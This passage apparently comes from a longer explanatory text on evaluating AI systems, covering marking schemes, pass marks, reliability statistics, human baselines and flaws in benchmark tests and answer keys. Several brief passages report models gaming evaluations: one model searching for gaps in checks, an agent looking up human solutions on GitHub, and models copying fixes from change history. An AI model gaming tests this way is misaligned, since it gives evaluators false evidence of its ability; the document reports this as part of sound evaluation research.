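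Having two experts draft marking schemes separately, then discuss every criterion that only one of them listed, is a better test than asking a second expert to approve a finished scheme. People will approve many schemes that they would not have written. When Patel and colleagues showed graders the automatic schemes, the graders rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable, although their own had often been different. If the two experts can't agree, the tester can mark the outputs under both schemes and report both scores.

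### Criteria drift

Even an expert working alone may not have a stable marking scheme. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after observing nine people who build products on language models grade outputs with an experimental tool. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but as they graded, they added criteria for kinds of failure they had not expected and reinterpreted old ones after seeing more examples.

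The same could happen to the lawyer with the German contract. She might not think to require that defined terms keep their capital letters until she reads a translation that turns "the Goods" into "the goods" and so loses the defined meaning. Forbidding her to add that criterion would make the scheme worse.

If the person writing the marking scheme has read outputs from only one system, her scheme will cover that system's typical mistakes and may omit those of its competitors, which biases it against the system she read. Someone who likes the system may instead bias the scheme in its favour, by relaxing a criterion each time the system fails it for what looks like a harmless reason.

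To keep the criteria from drifting during the final marking, the experts should first develop the scheme using outputs from several systems and from people, with the names removed. They should keep revising it until a new batch of outputs leads to no more changes, then fix the scheme and apply it to outputs that nobody used for the revision. If they later find a serious flaw, they can publish a new version, mark every system's outputs again and report the old and new scores together.

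Benchmark designers follow this advice to varying degrees. Singh and colleagues sorted their criteria into easy and hard ones by testing four earlier models. They ranked none of these four, but two came from the same Gemini family as one of the ranked models. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench*, a benchmark of 100 everyday jobs for AI assistants, and checked that its tasks were fair and suitably difficult by trying them on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both of which appear in the final ranking. They were therefore more likely to notice a task that was oddly hard or easy for these two models than one that caused problems only for the other ten.

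### Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking

Once judges have marked each criterion, the tester can score an answer by the share of criteria it meets or pass it only if it meets them all. This decision can affect the score more than the choice of AI model does. On BusinessCaseBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met an average of 88.4 per cent of the criteria per question, but met every criterion on only 49.6 per cent of questions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6 per cent by the first rule and 32.0 per cent by the second. The gap between the models was about 7 points by the first rule and nearly 18 by the second.

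Full passes are so much rarer because a system must meet every criterion to earn one. Suppose a task has ten criteria, a system meets each one 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent. The system would average 95 per cent in partial credit but fully pass only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). To fully pass 95 per cent of the time, it would have to meet each criterion about 99.5 per cent of the time. With 71 criteria, the average in MKA, a 95 per cent success rate on each would give a full pass less than 3 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues decline to report an all-or-nothing score because a single minor slip, by the system or by the judge, would fail the whole task.

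Sonnet gave a complete answer to almost 50 per cent of the questions in BusinessCaseBench, which has about 14 criteria per question. If its misses had fallen at random, the figure would have been roughly 19 per cent. The actual figure was higher because some marking schemes are short and because misses tend to cluster in the same weak answers. A good report therefore gives both the share of criteria met and the share of questions answered completely, since neither can be calculated from the other.

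ShellBench uses all-or-nothing marking, which can be harsh. In one task, the user asks for one restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at, and wants the assistant to name the files that settled the budget and timing. The assistant must search 180 files, including an old web page that lists one restaurant as open and an email that shows it is closed for a private party. Across all the models' 531 attempts, the models chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. Another 331 attempts met every criterion except naming the files, and they received the same mark as an attempt that sent the friends to a closed restaurant.

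The marking isn't unfair, since the user did ask for the files, but "28.6 per cent passed" is a poor description of how often the friends would have had dinner. Koc and colleagues marked the same outputs again without the criteria on naming sources or on avoiding outdated information. GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.5 to 74.7 per cent, and Muse Wonder 1.0, a weaker model from Meta, rose from 39.7 to 60.9. Codex, one of the five harnesses, moved from fourth place to first. The top four harnesses had started within 0.2 points of one another, so neither order is good evidence of which harness is best.

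All-or-nothing marking is easier to defend for criteria that guard against harm. Of the 26,151 ShellBench attempts that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 failed a safety criterion, for example by recommending that somebody pay a bill twice or by disclosing a private calendar entry. Correct work elsewhere does not make up for such a failure, but partial credit would hide it in the average. If the duty to report defects is worth 5 points out of 100, the flawed translation of the contract scores 95.

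PaperBench shows another way partial credit can overstate a system's ability. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4 per cent when the researchers marked only the criteria about writing code, ignoring whether it ran or gave the right results, but 24.4 per cent on the full scheme. Marks for intermediate steps help developers see progress, but someone who wants a working replication needs code that runs and gives the right results.

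For most professional tasks, the best rule combines the two. The experts mark a few criteria as essential, and an output that misses any of them fails. The other criteria earn partial credit towards a pass mark. For the translation, the essential criteria would be the obligations, the sums and the dates, and the lawyer could award points for style and layout.

### Setting a pass mark with the Angoff method

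A round pass mark such as 80 per cent has no justification of its own, because an easy test might deserve 95 per cent and a hard one 50. Many bodies that set professional examinations use a procedure that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to practise. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each question.

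Suppose five bilingual lawyers set the pass mark for a test with five clauses. The figures in this invented example are percentages.

| Clause | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price schedule | 95 | 98 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 95 |
| Delivery dates | 90 | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Reporting of defects | 70 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 75 | 74 |
| Limits on liability | 60 | 75 | 45 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
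| Termination | 75 | 85 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Expected number correct | 3.90 | 4.33 | 3.40 | 4.32 | 4.05 | 4.00 |

The borderline translator would get 4.00 out of 5 clauses right, so the pass mark is 80 per cent. The pass mark depends a good deal on who sat on the panel, and would be 83 per cent without Judge 3.

The method's best-known weakness is that people are bad at making the estimates it needs. *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) found that even teachers who knew their pupils misjudged how the borderline ones would do. Judges also tend to rate easy questions as harder than they are, and hard questions as easier. In 1993 a panel of the National Academy of Education in the United States called this way of setting standards fundamentally flawed, but other measurement specialists disputed this. Examination boards often try to correct the estimates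 by letting the judges discuss them, showing the judges how real candidates did, and asking for a second round of estimates.

When the test is for an AI system, the judges should see results from qualified people in the second round, not the system's own scores, because they may set the pass mark just above or just below those scores. A deeper problem is that the borderline candidate is a person, and an AI system can have very different strengths. It might get the hard liability clause right every time and still misread the defects clause every time. It would score 4 out of 5 and pass, as a borderline translator would, but with a fault that nobody would expect from a translator who can handle liability. The Angoff method therefore works better with a short list of essential criteria than on its own.

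### How often the system has to succeed

As well as a pass mark for each output, the criteria need to set how often the system has to reach it. METR's time horizons show how much this choice matters. In late 2025, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

The choice of pass mark also changed the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, much shorter than Opus's, but its 80 per cent horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer. METR has since revised its task suite and its figures, and both models' estimates were very uncertain. Still, the 50 per cent figure might reasonably matter to someone who can check every output and discard the failures, but even 80 per cent would be too low for someone who can't.

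An average success rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of single attempts on ShellBench. If it had the same chance on every task, it would pass three times in a row about 24 per cent of the time. It passed all three attempts on 48.8 per cent of tasks and failed all three on about a quarter. Astra is fairly dependable at some tasks and usually fails at others, which is more useful than an even success rate if the user can find out which tasks it handles well.

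Claims of very high reliability need many trials to support them. Suppose a vendor wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its system succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time. The test must be long enough that a system below 99 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. A system that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time completes n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299. If the test allows one failure, it needs 473 trials.

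| Success rate claimed, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The vendor has to choose its row and column before the test, because adding trials after each failure until the results look good would invalidate the calculation. The system also has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. A system that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time would almost always fail the 299-trial test, and even one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time would fail it about a quarter of the time.

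The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the jobs the system will do. Running one contract 299 times shows only how dependable the system is on that contract. Benchmarks with 100 or 200 tasks are too small to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, even if the system gets every task right.

### When people are the pass mark

If the claim is that a system can do a job as well as a qualified person, the natural pass mark is the score qualified people achieve. Using their score can also make a marking scheme usable when full marks are out of reach. Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original researchers' code to earn full marks on PaperBench, because such code is often incomplete or has bugs. Without a human baseline, a reader might take a score of 40 per cent for a clear failure.

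The PaperBench baseline came from eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one. They made three attempts at each of four papers, and the researchers used the best of the three. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 per cent for o1. That was a fair result for early 2025, but "people beat the model" leaves out several choices:

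- The human figure is the best of three attempts, while the figure for o1 is an average over repeated runs. The comparison is with a strong expert and says less about a typical one.
- The participants took the papers they felt most confident about, and only the leading attempt on each paper continued after the first week.
- They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline measures people with the tools of the time.
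- The model was ahead in the first hours, and people overtook it only after about a day. A limit of six hours would have reversed the verdict.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that many had weak designs or left out details that a reader would need. The paper recommends that testers say which population the people represent, recruit enough of them to estimate its performance, and check that they are qualified and motivated. People and systems should work on the same items, with comparable instructions, tools and time, and the same judges should mark both without knowing which is which. Where a fair comparison needs different conditions, such as a screen and breaks for people, the report should state the difference. It should also give the uncertainty in the human score, which is often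 larger than that in the system's score.

A human baseline also depends on whether it counts people who drop out. ARC Prize's human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable standard for efficiency, but it leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so it describes successful players rather than people in general.

A human baseline is the wrong pass mark when people are not good enough at the task, or when the user needs an absolute standard. If competent translators change an obligation in one contract out of twenty, a system that does the same works at a translator's level. But a buyer who would lose the business over a missed deadline would still want a lawyer to read the contract, as she would with a human translation.

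## Tests and answer keys as judges

Having an expert judge every answer, such as a lawyer reading every contract, is slow and expensive, and comparing a dozen models on a benchmark can take thousands of judgments. Most benchmarks therefore use an automatic check, a fixed program that returns pass or fail. It costs little to run and applies the same standard to every system. But if its author made a mistake, that mistake can affect how every system is graded.

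### How an automatic check reaches a verdict

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task is a report, or "issue", from one of 12 open-source projects, describing a problem that somebody has already fixed.

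OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark scores a model. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

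A final-state comparison inspects what a system left behind, such as files or database entries, and ignores how the system produced it. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a system carries out by typing commands to a computer, uses this method. If the task were to save an English version of the German contract, a crude check might look for a twelve-page document in the right folder. That check would pass both the translation with the faulty defects clause and twelve pages of nonsense.

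An answer key is even simpler. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, the model submits a short program that returns its answer. The benchmark checks the answer but not the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the point. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) also uses an answer key, for 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from dozens of academic subjects.

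All three methods can reject correct solutions if they check for something the task didn't require, and accept incorrect ones if they leave a requirement unchecked. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every correct answer to that question is marked wrong.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with a fuller review of the same work. METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as an agent that used tools and worked through many steps by itself. The issues had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the human-written tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found that none could be merged, meaning added to the project's official code, without substantial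 extra work.

Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests and so could be false passes. One of them got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four attempts usable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken a human. The tests therefore gave one false pass in four if passing means that the code does what the issue asked, and four in four if it means that the agent finished the job.

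Four attempts are far too few to estimate a rate. The reviewers also came from METR, not from the two projects, which have unusually strict standards.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixes some of these weaknesses. METR paid four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that experts had screened for fairness. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 patches by people, all of which had passed the tests and gone into the official code months or years earlier.

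The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, which shows how much their verdicts vary, even on code that a project has already accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On average, acceptance rates were about 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it.

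The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in the projects. If so, the 68 per cent baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a gap of 24 points. METR also tried a looser criterion, that the patch was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, and the scores were still roughly half those from the tests.

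Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which better instructions might have prevented. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The study shows that a SWE-bench score of 60 per cent doesn't mean a project could use the model's patches for 60 per cent of its issues. METR roughly estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the length of task it can manage, at 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

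Some checks accept work that is plainly wrong. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that ran corrupted outputs through the real checks of several benchmarks. The checks for at least 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted a defective output, as did those for 3 of 70 in TB-Science, a set of scientific tasks. The paper describes one faulty check that was supposed to measure how many of the genes a program listed really differed in activity between samples. The check looked only at genes on the correct list, so adding wrong genes did not lower a program's score.

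False passes are probably undercounted everywhere, because nobody complains about a pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the checks for one set of programming tasks, of which 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. One of those two was in a task about partial differential equations. The paper concludes that passing this task shows an agent can deliver a program that fits a specified interface, but not that the agent can solve the equations.

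### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores rose quickly at first, but then the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests had caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems.

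In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make a diagram tool show the data types that programmers declare in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original fix introduced but the task description never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails, even if its diagrams are correct. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover all three faults that the original fix dealt with. A further 5.1 per cent had other problems.

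The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best reported. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. Models that have already seen the answer are more likely to pass tests that require unstated details, so some of the passes on these tasks are suspect too.

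METR's maintainers found far fewer false fails. They looked at failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one. The two results are closer than they look. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent, and METR did not choose the patches at random. The two counts also measure different things. METR counted good patches that the tests had rejected, while OpenAI counted tests that could reject a good patch, and such a test causes no false fail if the model happens to write the solution the test's author expected.

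When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the public set) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review labelled 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken. OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30 per cent.

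The audit counted four kinds of defect. Some tests were too strict, some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. In the fourth kind, the tests barely covered the requested feature, so incomplete patches could pass. The AI-assisted review found this defect in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, while it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4 per cent.

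*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit published the day after OpenAI had recommended the benchmark, puts more weight on lenient tests. Its author checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that in many of them, the tests hardly checked the requested function. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another test wrongly requires the operator "is not one of" to return false for a number that isn't in the list, because the project's own code had that bug at the time.

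The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model had often failed, and it used records of failures, among other evidence, to filter SWE-bench Pro tasks. Lenient tests produce few failures, so an audit that starts from failures will tend to miss them, a bias that a random sample doesn't have.

A model that grades against an answer key, like a unit test, can fail a solution over details that the task never stated. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks that an AI agent built from past changes to Meta's code. Another model compares each new patch with the change that Meta's engineers made, which serves as the answer key. Three engineers reviewed 58 of this model's verdicts on 30 tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the model failed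 a patch that should have passed, and the original change contained details missing from the task description, such as the priority of an item.

The sample is small, with one reviewer per task, and the reviewers could see the grading model's reasoning, which may have biased them towards its verdict. They found no false passes, but a second experiment suggests that some occur. When Shahidi and colleagues submitted patches containing only the first half of the files from the original change, between 8 and 28 per cent passed.

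### What a score of 80.3 per cent means when 30 per cent of the tasks are broken

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a score above 70 per cent does not necessarily imply cheating, because the audit's definition of "broken" includes tests that are too easy to pass, and strict tests can sometimes still be passed. The table shows what the score implies under each of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, assuming that every task outside the count is sound.

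| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | AI-assisted count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest passes that must be on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with lenient tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other defects | about 26 | about 36 |
| Possible score on the sound tasks alone | 73–100% | 70–100% |

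Even if the model passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed about 26 to 36 tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made it likely to fail. It may have guessed the missing detail from the project's conventions or known the original fix. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's change history. The auditors may also have called some tasks broken that were only difficult.

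The model's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent, so the score doesn't show that the model can do 80 per cent of such work, and subtracting 30 points wouldn't correct the score. Anyone with the result for each task can narrow this range by recounting without the broken tasks, then reading the passes for signs of copying.

### Errors in answer keys

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, noticed puzzling questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own AI agent and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. For the other 20 per cent, the verdict depended on how one read the question.

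A published paper that contradicts an official answer doesn't prove it wrong, since papers can be wrong too. The rate also depends on the procedure. In a separate count on a health-focused part of the exam, experts disagreed with the key 18 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent under a procedure closer to FutureHouse's. None of these rates describes the whole exam, most of which covers other subjects.

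The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full. The organisers also accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, which raised the share with wrong official answers. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If models answer 80 per cent of the sound questions correctly, the filter keeps 190 of them. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, provided that no model repeats the mistake. The filter alone has then raised the error rate from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent.

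FutureHouse published a subset of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that had passed its check. Other researchers later produced HLE-Verified, which *Theoria* (2026) describes as a systematic validation that sorts the exam's questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A score on one of these subsets is not comparable with a score on the original exam.

Epoch AI, which owns FrontierMath, found errors in its own benchmark. At the first release, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* explains that this estimate covered hopelessly ambiguous questions, wrong answers and faults in the scoring program. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a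 human review would follow.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addresses errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. The earlier estimate of 7 per cent was therefore too low by a factor of six, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems.

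Correcting the answer key raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts. This is to be expected, because when the official answer is a wrong number, a model that solves the problem loses the point, and a model that fails is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. The errors therefore lower every model's score, and lower the best models' scores most.

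Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, points out that the errors invalidated the earlier absolute scores, even though correcting them did not change which model was ahead. The effect on a single score could be large. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. Suppose a model had scored 18 out of 50, or 36 per cent, with all 19 of these problems marked wrong. If its answers to the 12 corrected problems had been right all along, its new score would be 30 out of 43, or about 70 per cent.

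### When most of the passes are false

When tasks are very hard, even a small rate of false passes can make most reported passes wrong. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and solves 20. The check passes all 20, but it also wrongly passes 5 per cent of the 980 failures, which is 49. Only 20 of the 69 passes, or about 29 per cent, are real. Yet the check judged 951 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, and anyone told that it was 95 per cent accurate would be inclined to trust it.

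If a system solves a share s of the tasks, the check passes a share f of its incorrect solutions and the check fails a share m of its correct ones, then the share of passes that are correct is s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f]. The table assumes that m = 0.

| Tasks truly solved | Score reported if 5% of failures pass | Share of those passes that are real | Share that are real if only 1% of failures pass |
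|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 81.0% | 99% | 99.8% |

A check that is good enough for routine tasks can be nearly useless for open problems, because systems rarely solve them and false passes can outnumber real solutions. Proof checkers produce far fewer false passes, which is one reason to use them in mathematics.

Repeated attempts don't solve the problem of false passes. If each attempt at a task has a 2 per cent chance of being right, a system that keeps trying until the check passes will still deliver a real solution only 29 per cent of the time. For this reason, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* treats false passes and false fails as unequal. A false fail denies the system credit, but false passes limit how accurate its output can become through repeated attempts.

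The rate of false passes also depends on the system being tested. If a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of honest but failed attempts, it may pass far more failures from a model that looks for gaps in the check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. A rate measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for newer ones.

### How to audit a test or an answer key

The auditor should begin with a random sample of all the tasks, including those that every system passes. A sample of 100 is enough to reveal a serious problem. If 30 are broken, the true share of broken tasks is probably between 21 and 39 per cent. She should also draw a random sample of the outputs that passed. If she examines 59 and finds no false pass, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the passes are false. When few outputs pass, as with very hard tasks, she should examine them all.

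Next, qualified people should solve the sampled tasks from the description, without seeing the official answer or the tests. If their answer differs from the key, or the tests reject their code, the auditor has to find out which is right. A person who sees the official answer first may notice only what supports it, and will find it hard to judge whether the description gave enough information. The engineers in OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit sensibly formed their judgement before they looked at the AI's analysis, but they had already seen the original fix.

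The auditor should also test the check itself with outputs whose quality she knows. The official solution and a correct solution written differently should both pass. An empty submission, a half-finished one and one with a deliberate error should all fail. Shahidi and colleagues' half-finished patches are a good model for this step.

An auditor who only suspects a defect should reproduce it before counting it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 coding tasks in which two AI models followed this rule. To report a test as too strict, for example, they had to produce an alternative fix and show that the test rejected it. The models still had to judge whether the alternative was reasonable, so a person should review these cases. The auditor may need checking as well. *Veritas* tested its AI auditor on one correct check and one with a planted defect.

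The auditor should examine surprising results even if they fall outside the sample, such as a pass on a task that experts consider impossible, a task that weak models pass and strong ones fail, or a question on which several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer. This means reading the full record of each attempt as well as the output. In its 2025 study, METR found that the agent had several times looked up the human solution on GitHub, and excluded those runs. Had METR relied on the tests alone, any of those runs that passed would have counted as successes.

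After the audit, the benchmark's owner should publish a new numbered version with a dated list of changes, and keep the old version available. Epoch did this for FrontierMath. The owner will have to remove some tasks, because repairs often fail. In the audit of 2,265 coding tasks, the usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the description without revealing the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. The report should also identify the auditor, since a developer that audits a benchmark on which it competes has an interest in the outcome.

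Finally, the owner should rescore every system, not only those whose developers ask for it. If only the answer key has changed, the owner can regrade stored answers in minutes. If the wording of a question has changed, the systems have to attempt it again. Until every system has been rescored, old and new scores shouldn't be ranked together. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected FrontierMath with an older model's score on the original would count the effect of Epoch's corrections as progress in AI.

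## Choosing human judges

Auditing a test, or judging output that can't be checked automatically, requires people who can do the task themselves. But the person hiring these judges often can't do the task. For example, a purchasing manager who reads no German can't directly tell whether a lawyer has assessed a translated contract well.

### How a non-expert can recognise an expert

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. The novice can't check those truths, so Goldman suggests five other kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what third parties (including the bodies that award credentials) think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

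Suppose an AI system translates a German contract into English, and the translation limits the seller's liability to cases of "gross negligence". One lawyer, Weber, passes the clause because this is the usual English for *grobe Fahrlässigkeit*. Another, Shaw, fails it because the German term has a settled meaning in German law but "gross negligence" has none in English contract law, so the translation may have changed the seller's obligations.

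The manager can't judge the law, but she can see whether Weber answers Shaw's objection or only repeats that the translation is the usual one. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of who knows more, but warns that a quick, polished reply may only show practice at debating.

If several of Weber's colleagues also pass the clause, she should ask how they reached their opinion. Say that each lawyer passes 80 per cent of sound clauses and 20 per cent of faulty ones. If she starts out undecided and hears only from Weber, his pass raises the probability that the clause is sound to 80 per cent. A colleague's pass then multiplies the odds by this ratio:

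P(colleague passes it, given that Weber did and it is sound) / P(colleague passes it, given that Weber did and it is faulty)

If the colleague reads the clause independently, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 94 per cent. If he only looks up the term in the glossary Weber used, he will pass the clause whether or not it is sound. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 80 per cent however many colleagues do the same.

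Both lawyers have law degrees, so their credentials don't help in choosing between them, but their financial interests might. Weber may advise the company that sells the AI system, and Shaw's firm may sell translations. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company funding.

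Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. The manager could likewise find out which lawyer's past warnings about contracts came true, although a bad clause may take years to end up in court.

Some doubt that such evidence helps a novice much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as Goldman posed it. But unlike Goldman's novice, someone testing an AI system can plant errors in a few translations, give them to both lawyers and see who finds them. She doesn't need to know German law to mark the results, because she has a list of the errors.

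### Doing the work and understanding it

The sociologists Collins and Evans, in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field well enough to add to it. People with interactional expertise know enough to discuss the work with those who do it, but can't do it themselves. The standard example is Collins himself, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he can discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't do the experiments or the mathematics.

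Weber and Shaw have contributory expertise on the liability clause if they draft such contracts. A contract manager who has sat through hundreds of negotiations may have interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) claim that such a person can understand enough to make technical judgements as well as a practitioner. They call the strongest version of this claim a bold conjecture, and say the understanding probably fades without regular contact with practitioners.

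If Collins and Evans are right, the contract manager could follow the dispute about "gross negligence" and perhaps settle it. But he might not have noticed the problem on page nine by himself. Collins and Evans test interactional expertise through conversation, whereas a judge of AI output often has to find faults that nobody has mentioned. A tester can therefore use people with interactional expertise to weigh objections, but should rely on practitioners to find them.

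Contributory expertise doesn't require formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists advised the local sheep farmers. The farmers had no scientific qualifications but knew more than the scientists about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. Collins and Evans conclude that experience matters more than credentials, and that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. By the same reasoning, a famous AI researcher is no better able to judge the liability clause than the purchasing manager.

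### When different judges reached different verdicts

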